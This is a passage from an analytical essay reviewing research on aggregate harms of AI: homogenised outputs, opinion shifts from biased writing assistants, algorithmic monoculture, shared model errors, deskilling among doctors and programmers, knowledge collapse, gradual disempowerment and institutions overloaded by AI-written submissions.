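Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had asked people the same questions. Humans have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The researchers tried to collect human answers, but the attempt failed because they suspected that AI had written most of them. A supervised collection, in which participants had no access to AI, would show whether people answer these requests as similarly as models do. Kim and colleagues quote partial evidence from Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's were.

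Much of the dispute is about how the metaphors are distributed. Jiang and colleagues described two visible clusters, rivers and weavers, while Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. Yet the river appeared in 90 per cent of the original answers they examined and in 80.5 per cent of answers from 15 newer models. That share matters more for effects on a population than the number of rarer metaphors.

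How often models repeat the same idea depends partly on how people ask. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could classify. That share fell to about 35 per cent when they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would write. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise measurably, and most users presumably don't add such instructions.

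### From suggestions to opinions

People adopt a fair amount of what an AI tells them. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI's was different, and in 0.3 per cent of those where it was the same. The AI was biased, so participants who followed it took on some of its bias.

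Political opinions can move in the same way. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about public issues such as the death penalty while an AI set up to favour one side offered to complete their sentences. In a survey afterwards, the participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. A summary by Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

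Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in participants' opinions, the lead author told Neuroscience News in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. She had expected either to protect them, as it does with misinformation. The result is less surprising if the suggestions were not misinformation. A sentence that defends one side of the death penalty debate is legitimate, and a reviewer who saw it alone would have no reason to block it. The problem is the response policy of suggesting the same side to everyone.

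The experiments show the effect of a deliberate bias. A commercial assistant's unintended bias might be much weaker. A survey taken right after a writing task also cannot show whether the change lasts. But even a much smaller shift could still matter if enough people experienced it.

### A small shift in an election

Suppose ten million people vote in an election between two candidates. Four million of them have used the same assistant to read about the issues. Its answers are accurate and polite, but they tend to begin with the economy, which is one candidate's strongest subject. As a result, her support among these users is 0.5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. (This is half a per cent of people changing their vote, a different unit from half a point on a five-point scale.)

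Only 1 user in 200, or 20,000 people, votes differently. The candidate's share of the whole vote rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 percentage points. Since each of those votes would otherwise have gone to her opponent, the margin moves by twice as much, 0.4 points or 40,000 votes. That would decide only a very close election, but such elections do happen.

Such an effect would also be hard to detect. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of 0.5 percentage points in an evenly divided electorate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Together, the two groups would be more than a hundred times the size of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' total sample.

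In this example, if half of the four million had used an assistant that leaned equally towards the other candidate, the two effects would have cancelled out. Competition between companies therefore offers some protection, but only if their models lean in different directions.

### How the results return

Text that people write with AI help becomes part of the training data for later models and influences what other people consider normal. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could entrench beliefs, including false ones. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and use loss of diversity across a group as its observable sign.

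In their mathematical model, N agents try to estimate some quantity while learning from one another through an AI. Two numbers, λ₁ and λ₂, describe how much the people and the AI trust each other. The outcome depends on whether

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

is above or below 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, the group's beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.0 they still tended towards it, but the agents became overconfident. At 1.1, every simulation ended with the group agreeing on something false.

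The expression resembles the multiplier in a conversation where each reply feeds the user's anger. An opinion passes from a person to the AI and then back to everyone, who may take it as fresh evidence even though some of it came from them. Above the threshold, these repeated opinions outweigh new information. The threshold gets easier to reach as more people join. If trust is equal in both directions, each trust value must exceed about 0.032 with 1,001 agents, but only 0.001 with 1,000,001.

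The model shows that a population can move abruptly from learning the truth to reinforcing an error, even if the quality of each exchange stays the same. Its figures are not predictions about a real chatbot. Such predictions would require measuring the two kinds of trust and accounting for the fact that real people use several AI systems, trust them to different degrees and have many other sources of information.

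Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in public records of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. They found sudden and lasting falls in diversity after new versions came out. The timing fits their hypothesis, because beliefs that a model absorbs in training reach users through a new version. It would fit equally well if different people had started using the service, or if the new version's strengths had changed what people used it for. To separate these explanations, a developer could move a random half of its users to a new version and compare what the two halves wrote over the following months.

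### Whether AI is narrowing science

The largest study of narrowing outside the laboratory is of scientific research. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify roughly 311,000 papers whose research used AI, out of 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

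As a group, however, the AI papers covered a narrower range. Hao and colleagues gave each paper an embedding, took batches of papers, and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to the paper farthest from it. By this measure, AI research was 4.63 per cent narrower than other research. The gap appeared in all six disciplines studied and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, so more researchers seem to have been building on the same results without responding to each other.

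Most of the papers predate chatbots and used older methods, such as programs that classify images, so this does not prove that chatbots make scientists think alike. Hao and colleagues' explanation is that AI draws scientists towards topics that already have a lot of data, because it works best there, but they admit that they cannot fully establish causation.

The 4.63 per cent is a gap between AI papers and other papers, not a fall in the breadth of science as a whole. AI papers make up only 0.75 per cent of the total. Science would become narrower only if researchers who took up AI abandoned topics that nobody else then pursued. Following the same researchers before and after they adopted AI would help to show whether they do. The study is most like the short stories in its incentive, since a scientist gains from using AI whether or not the field as a whole loses.

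### When a more accurate algorithm makes decisions worse

Similarity can also cause harm where variety has no value in itself, as in hiring, where an employer wants good staff rather than varied opinions about applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two firms can end up with worse employees in total if both use the same algorithm, even when it judges applicants more accurately than either firm could alone. Economists call this sharing a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing one crop everywhere. The loss can occur without a shock, such as a disease that kills the whole crop, which is the usual worry about monocultures.

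A simpler example than their model gives the same result. Two firms each have one vacancy. One applicant is exceptional, and the rest are equally ordinary. A firm relying on its own judgement identifies the exceptional applicant half the time, and the two firms' mistakes are independent. A commercial algorithm identifies her 70 per cent of the time. Neither the firms nor the algorithm ever mistake an ordinary applicant for her. If both firms make her an offer, she picks one at random, and a firm that misses or loses her hires someone ordinary.

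When both firms rely on their own judgement, both overlook her in 25 cases out of 100, and one of them hires her in the other 75. When both use the algorithm, both overlook her in 30 cases, and one of them hires her in the other 70. She is hired less often even though each firm now recognises her in 70 per cent of cases, up from 50.

The firms will adopt the algorithm anyway. The table shows how many times out of 100 a firm hires her, depending on its own method and its rival's.

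| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5 | 35 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each hires the exceptional candidate 35 times instead of 37.5. An auditor who tested the algorithm, or asked either firm whether it had chosen sensibly, would find nothing wrong.

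The example also suggests two remedies. If one firm used the algorithm and the other its own judgement, both would miss her only 15 times in 100. A shared system could also combine the algorithm's findings with both firms' own assessments and miss her only when all three did, 7.5 times in 100. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes the general argument that one algorithm could use all the information available to many separate ones and match or beat them. The harm in the hiring example comes from losing independent information, which firms can avoid while still sharing a system.

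Other recent theory suggests that the losses are limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also argues that a common algorithm can do only modest harm to total welfare if firms are free to refuse it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that welfare can fall in one type of hiring market when everyone acts in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly when firms act strategically on an algorithm's output instead of just following it. These results make it harder to argue that shared algorithms will ruin labour markets, but they are mostly about total welfare, which can stay high even if the same people lose every time.

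### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several models restores independence only if they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this with two collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the other collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

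Models from the same company shared more errors. Less predictably, more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, models will make fewer errors as they improve, but the remaining errors will be more widely shared. This also affects safety testing, since developers often use one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

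Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, for much the same reason that unrelated requests were in the study of metaphors. Some wrong answers are tempting, and human candidates often choose them too. An answer key can also be wrong, in which case accurate models will agree on the correct answer and be marked as making the same mistake. This might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

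An October 2026 test of legal knowledge shows how shared errors limit the benefit of combining models' answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. For comparison, if 15 advisers were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The variance formula for correlated estimates implies that shared errors similarly limit the benefit of averaging.

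Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market with real CVs. Up to 20 firms recruited for the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If they all used the same ranking, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20 per cent got none.

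Using a mixture of models therefore helped a great deal compared with using a single one, but the models' decisions were still far from independent. How unfair it was to reject the 20 per cent depends on how many of them were suited to the job. Some may not have been, and 20 competent human recruiters would have turned them down too. Having human recruiters rank the same CVs separately would show how many of these rejections come from the models' shared habits.

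### Narrower than what?

At least one experiment found that AI made a collection of ideas more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. In *How AI ideas affect the creativity, diversity, and evolution of human ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed more than 800 people example ideas and then asked them for their own, which became examples for later participants. The collection became more varied when many of the examples came from ChatGPT.

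This need not contradict the story experiment, because the comparison groups were different. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw nobody else's ideas, while the participants without AI in the later experiment saw ideas from earlier participants. People also copy one another, so AI may narrow a group's ideas compared with solitary work but widen them compared with ordinary social influence. A single experiment could test this by randomly giving people no examples, human examples or AI examples, letting them write their own prompts, and passing the results on for several rounds.

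Some convergence is desirable. If a million people ask whether antibiotics cure colds and all get the same correct answer, the fall in variety is a public benefit. Work on shared errors therefore counts only wrong answers. Researchers could test whether AI spreads truth or error in a given field by giving groups of experts the same questions, with and without AI help, and marking their answers against a carefully checked key. If AI mainly spreads knowledge, agreement should rise only on right answers. Metaphors and many political choices have no answer key, so convergence on them needs a different justification.

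Sceptics can add that none of this began with AI. Newspapers, television and search engines have long put the same material in front of millions of people. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans, who also co-wrote the study of AI in science, reported in *Electronic publication and the narrowing of science and scholarship* that as journals went online, researchers cited fewer articles, and more recent ones.

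The objection is fair, and existing evidence does little to answer it. Digital Watch reports in *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* that biased sentence completions moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did. That suggests an assistant may persuade people more strongly than a newspaper column does, but not that it makes opinions across a population less varied, since competing assistants could push people in different directions. A direct test would randomly assign people to research the same public questions for several months with an AI assistant, a search engine or a set of newspapers, and then compare the spread of opinion within each group. The AI group should have a choice of assistants from several companies, because newspaper readers can usually choose a rival paper too.

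## How repeated delegation erodes skill and human control

An AI system can also contribute to aggregate harm by repeatedly helping the same person. Delegation means handing a task or decision to a system. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because the system does the work.

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year and needs to read about 500 of them unaided to stay good at it. Software as accurate as she is can save her three minutes on each scan. Handing over one scan doesn't weaken her skill, and she can hand over about 4,500 before she has too few left to practise on. If she hands over all 5,000, she saves 250 hours a year but gradually loses the ability to read scans, even if the software reads every one correctly.

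As with the surplus of accountants, handing over scans does no harm up to a threshold, here the point where she no longer gets enough practice. The benefit is immediate, while the loss of skill comes months later and matters only when the software is missing or wrong. Until then her results look as good as ever, so neither she nor her hospital has much reason to notice. The loss may also harm other people, such as trainees she can no longer teach.

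As Li and colleagues point out, growing reliance on an assistant may also leave no clear record. Researchers have to take the assistant away to find out what people can still do without it.

### Doctors on days without the software

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

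The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate because doctors find adenomas more often in men. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and several other factors. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find, and that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI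 were chosen at random. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may not have missed more of the growths that matter most.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study. In a larger trial in Norway, neither experienced nor less experienced doctors did significantly worse after AI was removed than before they used it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2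 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. When the Polish doctors worked without the software, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss that fades soon after doctors stop using the software would therefore show up in Poland but not in Norway.

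The two results are also closer than they look. Both studies report an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI divided by the odds before, so a ratio below 1 means a decline. The 95 per cent interval was 0.53 to 0.89 for the Polish doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegians. Both intervals include a moderate decline, such as a ratio of 0.85. The Norwegian trial also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, which are presumably the easiest to miss. Its experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

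Okumura and colleagues observed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. But as Pedersen and colleagues note, doctors can also improve over three years, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill from using the software. A clearer test would randomly assign half of a group of doctors to use the software for a year, have both halves work without it at regular intervals, and record how long each examination took.

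### Learning with an assistant

The Polish doctors had a skill to lose, with 28 years' experience on average, but beginners may never acquire one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

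The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the unaided group did better because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

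| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 | 86% |

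Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that people without AI averaged 67 per cent. So the participants who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who worked alone. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious and might have done well anyway.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial did not measure what either group remembered a month later. Participants also used the AI through a chat window, where they had to describe what they wanted. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which need less involvement from the user. Their pilot studies suggest that the habit of using AI is already strong. In one, 35 per cent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25 per cent did so despite an explicit warning.

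The assistant's design can also matter. In a school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, setting up the chatbot as a tutor reduced the harm to learning.

Some effects of delegation appear too quickly to be caused by forgetting. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half of the people had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. People who had used the assistant did worse and were more willing to skip problems, even though wrong answers carried no penalty.

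They can hardly have forgotten fractions over 15 problems. Perhaps the other group benefited from the practice, or perhaps getting answers without effort had made unaided work feel less worthwhile. The Polish researchers also suspect motivation, telling Scientific American that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI. If motivation is the main cause, people should recover once they get used to working alone again, which would fit the Norwegian result.

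Longer reliance may erode skill further. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, but the accountants' case is closer to the radiologist's than any hour-long experiment is.

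### When losing a skill does harm

People often lose skills without much regret. Few sailors can still work out their position from the stars, because satellite navigation is easier and more accurate, and they can use the time they once spent learning the method for something else. If the system does the job better than the person did, deskilling may be acceptable.

Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised colonoscopy trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without, a gain of 8 points. Suppose that a clinic had this gain in examinations with AI and the Polish loss of 6 points in those without. If it used AI for a share p of its examinations, overall detection would rise when 8p was greater than 6(1 − p), or when p was above 43 per cent.

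Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that, in some trials, the doctors working without AI had already lost skill by using it at other times, which would make AI look better than it is. If that loss accounted for the full 6 points, AI would improve on the doctors' original performance by only 2 points, and a clinic would have to use it for more than 75 per cent of examinations to perform better overall than it did before adopting AI. Zhou thinks this idea is hard to support without looking more closely at how each trial worked.

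Losing a skill becomes harmful when people need it to check an AI system, to cope when the system fails, or to form a judgement that ought to be their own.

People can check a machine's work without everyone keeping the skill it replaces, and sometimes without using that skill at all. A sailor who doubts a satellite reading can compare it with a lighthouse on the chart. A doctor who supervises an AI often has no such independent reference and must rely on skill. Suppose the AI misses 5,000 cancers in a million scans and doctors in good practice catch 60 per cent of those misses, leaving 2,000 patients undiagnosed. If the doctors lose practice and catch only 20 per cent, that number rises to 4,000. The AI would have to halve its misses to make up for that decline. Many systems do improve that much, but an organisation that relies on human supervision should find out whether its supervisors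 are getting worse.

How well people can cope with a failure depends on how many need help at the same time. If one radiologist can no longer read scans well without software, a colleague can take over when it breaks down. If every hospital in the country uses the same software and no radiologist still practises reading scans without it, one fault can leave nobody to take over. A weekend sailor may not need to practise with a sextant, but a navy that expects an enemy to jam satellite signals has good reason to keep some officers in practice.

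Judgement is different because a small reserve of experts cannot supply it for everyone else. A voter who lets an assistant settle every political question may end up with defensible opinions, yet be unable to explain them or notice when they no longer fit what she cares about. People have always borrowed opinions from newspapers, priests and friends, and it is hard to say how much borrowing is too much. But a more accurate system would not solve the voter's problem, though it would solve the radiologist's.

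### Fewer people learning the trade

Employers have an incentive to automate the work that beginners learn from. In studies that Shen and Tamkin review, less experienced workers generally gained the most speed from AI, in fields including call centres, law and programming. If a firm can get beginners' work done without them, it may stop hiring beginners. It can still hire experts trained elsewhere, at least while other firms keep training them.

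The effect on a profession could be too slow to notice. Suppose a profession has 30,000 experts with 30-year careers, so that 1,000 retire each year and firms train 1,000 replacements. If every firm halves its training, the number of experts falls by less than 2 per cent in the first year. After 10 years there are 25,000 left, and after 30 years only 15,000. Whether that is a problem depends on how much of their work still needs doing by then, which firms have to guess decades in advance.

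Some expert knowledge is never written down, and beginners learn it by working beside experts. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes an earlier economic model by Ide in which automating entry-level work can reduce long-term growth by interrupting this learning.

### The model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model knowledge that people produce as a by-product of solving their own problems. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own system, but she may also learn something that would help thousands of others.

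In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge to interpret it. People's effort produces both, but they have a private incentive to produce only specific knowledge, because each person adds too little to general knowledge to affect their own results. In the basic version of the model, AI supplies only specific knowledge.

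General knowledge, X, is the precision of a community's best estimate of how the world works. It changes from one period to the next according to

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ) + Σ².

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. More accurate AI reduces e, because people already have a good answer to their own problem. Less effort means less general knowledge in the next period. That makes specific knowledge less useful, which gives people even less reason to put in effort.

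This spiral can reach zero if the elasticity of effort, ε, is above 4, but not if it is below 4. The elasticity is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. When knowledge, X, is small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If knowledge halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the earlier effort. With ε = 2, people still make half their earlier effort, so knowledge recovers. With ε = 6, they make an eighth, so it keeps falling.

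When ε is above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it as long as the AI's accuracy stays below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the community eventually loses its general knowledge, however much it started with. When ε is below 4, this collapse does not happen, but more accurate AI still lowers the long-run level of knowledge. In both cases, under a technical condition, people's long-run welfare falls once accuracy passes some point. This can happen even if the recommendations contain no errors, and each one helps the person who receives it.

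An elasticity of 4 is high. At that level, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning would reduce effort by about 34 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that compulsory training makes effort less elastic in medicine, whereas people who answer strangers' questions for free can stop whenever they like. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) note that Acemoglu and colleagues' paper does not estimate how strongly people cut back, although its result depends on this. They propose measuring the response field by field, since one figure for a whole society might hide large differences.

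They also argue that people may spend the time AI saves them on harder problems, and so produce new general knowledge. If that were common, they say, the central mechanism would fail. The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is also doubtful, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In one extension of the model, AI does generate some general knowledge, but not enough to replace human effort fully. The community can still end up in a low-knowledge state, though its knowledge does not fall to zero.

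Robbins raises another objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. In the model, each generation consists of identical people and disappears before the next one arrives. Real generations overlap and people differ, so some older people keep teaching regardless of the current incentives. Robbins argues that including these people would change the results about when knowledge is stable.

According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the model's policy advice amounts to a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. In medicine, a cap would mean giving patients worse advice now to protect doctors' knowledge later. Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible.

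They prefer better ways of pooling what people learn, which raise welfare in the model without making anyone's advice worse. But the benefits of pooling diminish. In very large communities, the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, so each tenfold increase in that number raises it by the same amount.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

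The clearest real-world sign of the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly ask and answer technical questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar websites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This comparison makes a general decline in such sites a less likely explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues cite similar evidence from Wikipedia, where reading and writing fell in subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

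A programmer can usually get an answer faster by asking ChatGPT than by posting a question publicly and waiting for a stranger to reply. But the answer stays private, so other people, including the developers of later models, can't use it as they could a public one.

Fewer questions do not necessarily mean less knowledge, because many of the missing ones may have been repeats that the site had already answered. Kallel and El Louadi also warn that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count it. If programmers still solve new problems and record the answers privately, better sharing could recover that knowledge, but there is less to share if they have stopped solving them.

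Researchers could test this by following newly released software, whose faults no model could have seen in training. They could measure how long a correct explanation of each fault takes to appear anywhere in public, and compare this with similar software from before 2022. If explanations now take longer or never appear, the decline has reached new knowledge as well as repeated questions.

### Institutions that no longer need people

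Delegation can also weaken people's influence without anybody losing a skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. A company needs staff, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can strike, resign or refuse to cooperate if an institution treats them badly. As an institution delegates more of this work to AI, it needs people less, and their refusal does it less harm.

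In a hypothetical tax office with 10,000 clerks, AI takes over another tenth of the cases each year and handles them faster and more fairly than the clerks did. After ten years, a new government orders the office to harass its political opponents with false tax demands. Ten years earlier, thousands of clerks would have had to go along with this, and some would have refused or told a newspaper. Now the government needs only a few administrators who can change the system's instructions. An inspector who checked the AI's work over the ten years before the order would have found nothing wrong.

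Human control can erode without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a scenario by Critch and Russell (2023) in which companies automate their internal work to operate faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster. A company that kept people involved out of principle would be at a disadvantage.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving while it still needed many human supervisors, those supervisors would keep their influence. That would limit the process, but it would not restore the influence of the clerks whom AI had already replaced.

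A deeper objection is that people can have influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies compete for their votes. Norway's government has received large oil revenues for decades and still answers to its citizens. Someone who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers respect election results, and AI might replace many of those people, and that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. The two sides disagree about whether laws and elections can sustain themselves or ultimately depend on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate.

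Delegation can also increase a person's influence. Someone who hires a lawyer delegates work to get more of what she wants, and an assistant that drafts complaints or reads a council's accounts could do the same for people who can't afford a lawyer. The effect of delegation therefore depends largely on whom the AI works for. Citizens with capable assistants of their own might regain some of the leverage that the clerks in the tax office lose to a government-controlled system.

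The argument so far is about what could happen. To help test it, researchers could compare public agencies that have automated most of their casework with similar agencies that have not, and follow both for several years. They could record how often complaints change a decision and how often staff report abuses. If the automated agencies were just as responsive, that would suggest that rules and elections, more than the need for staff, keep agencies responsive.

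## How acceptable submissions in bulk overload institutions

AI can also cause trouble for an institution that has delegated nothing to it, because people may use an assistant to write to the institution. Courts, employers, journals and planning offices set their procedures when a serious letter or application took hours to write. That effort limited how many submissions arrived. It also suggested that the sender cared about the task and could do it well, since few people would otherwise spend an evening on it. If an assistant can write an honest, relevant letter in a minute, both effects weaken, even if every letter deserves a reply.

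### A queue near its limit

Suppose that an office handles submissions one at a time, at an average rate of μ a day, and that λ arrive each day. If arrivals are random and independent, handling times vary randomly (in what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and nobody gives up waiting, the long-run average time from arrival to decision is

1/(μ − λ) days.

If an office can process an average of 100 submissions a day (μ = 100), a submission takes 0.05 days on average when 80 arrive each day, 0.2 days when 95 arrive, and a full day when 99 arrive. A 24 per cent rise in submissions, from 80 to 99, makes the average submission take 20 times as long. Staff cannot save spare time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, so an office with little slack takes a long time to clear each small backlog. Above 100 submissions a day, the backlog grows without limit. At 120 it grows by 20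 a day, and after 250 working days it reaches 5,000 submissions, or 50 days' work.

An additional submission can delay other people more than its sender. If daily submissions rise from 95 to 96, the average wait rises from 0.2 to 0.25 days. The additional sender waits 0.25 days, while the other 95 each wait 0.05 days longer, or 4.75 days in total. A reviewer who read only the additional submission would not see this delay.

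Real offices have several staff, deal with urgent cases first and receive bursts of mail before deadlines. These details change the figures, but delays still tend to rise steeply as arrivals approach capacity.

### Friction as a filter

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the problem congested bureaucracy. Filing an appeal or requesting public records takes time, which they argue has kept the number of submissions within what staff can read. AI cuts much of that time, but many agencies are still legally required to process every submission. Each person has a reason to submit more to get noticed, but if everyone does, processing slows down for all of them. Agencies may then introduce complicated forms or paid priority, which are hardest on people with little time or money.

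After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records. Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The case shows that ordinary requests can overwhelm an office. But the activists coordinated their campaign and did not need AI, so it does not show that many people using AI assistants independently would have the same effect.

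A similar imbalance can arise in public debate, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call an epistemic flood. AI makes plausible text, audio and video easy to produce, but checking them is still slow. To correct one false claim, journalists or officials may have to find its variants, trace its source, write a reply and get it to the people who saw the claim. True and well-meant material adds to this work, because someone has to check it to know that it is true.

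The two main examples of this second problem are less convincing as cases of harmless output, because a competent reviewer would have rejected both. One is a set of automated phone calls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters from voting in a primary. The other is a fake video of Ukraine's president calling for surrender, which appeared in 2022, before general-purpose AI tools were widely available. These examples show that checking takes a lot of work, but the idea that acceptable material will overload institutions is still a prediction.

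### Courts without a spare judge

In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting submissions after receiving about five times its usual number, a surge attributed to language models. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) contrast the magazine with the American federal courts, which cannot simply refuse to hear cases and need an act of Congress to add judges.

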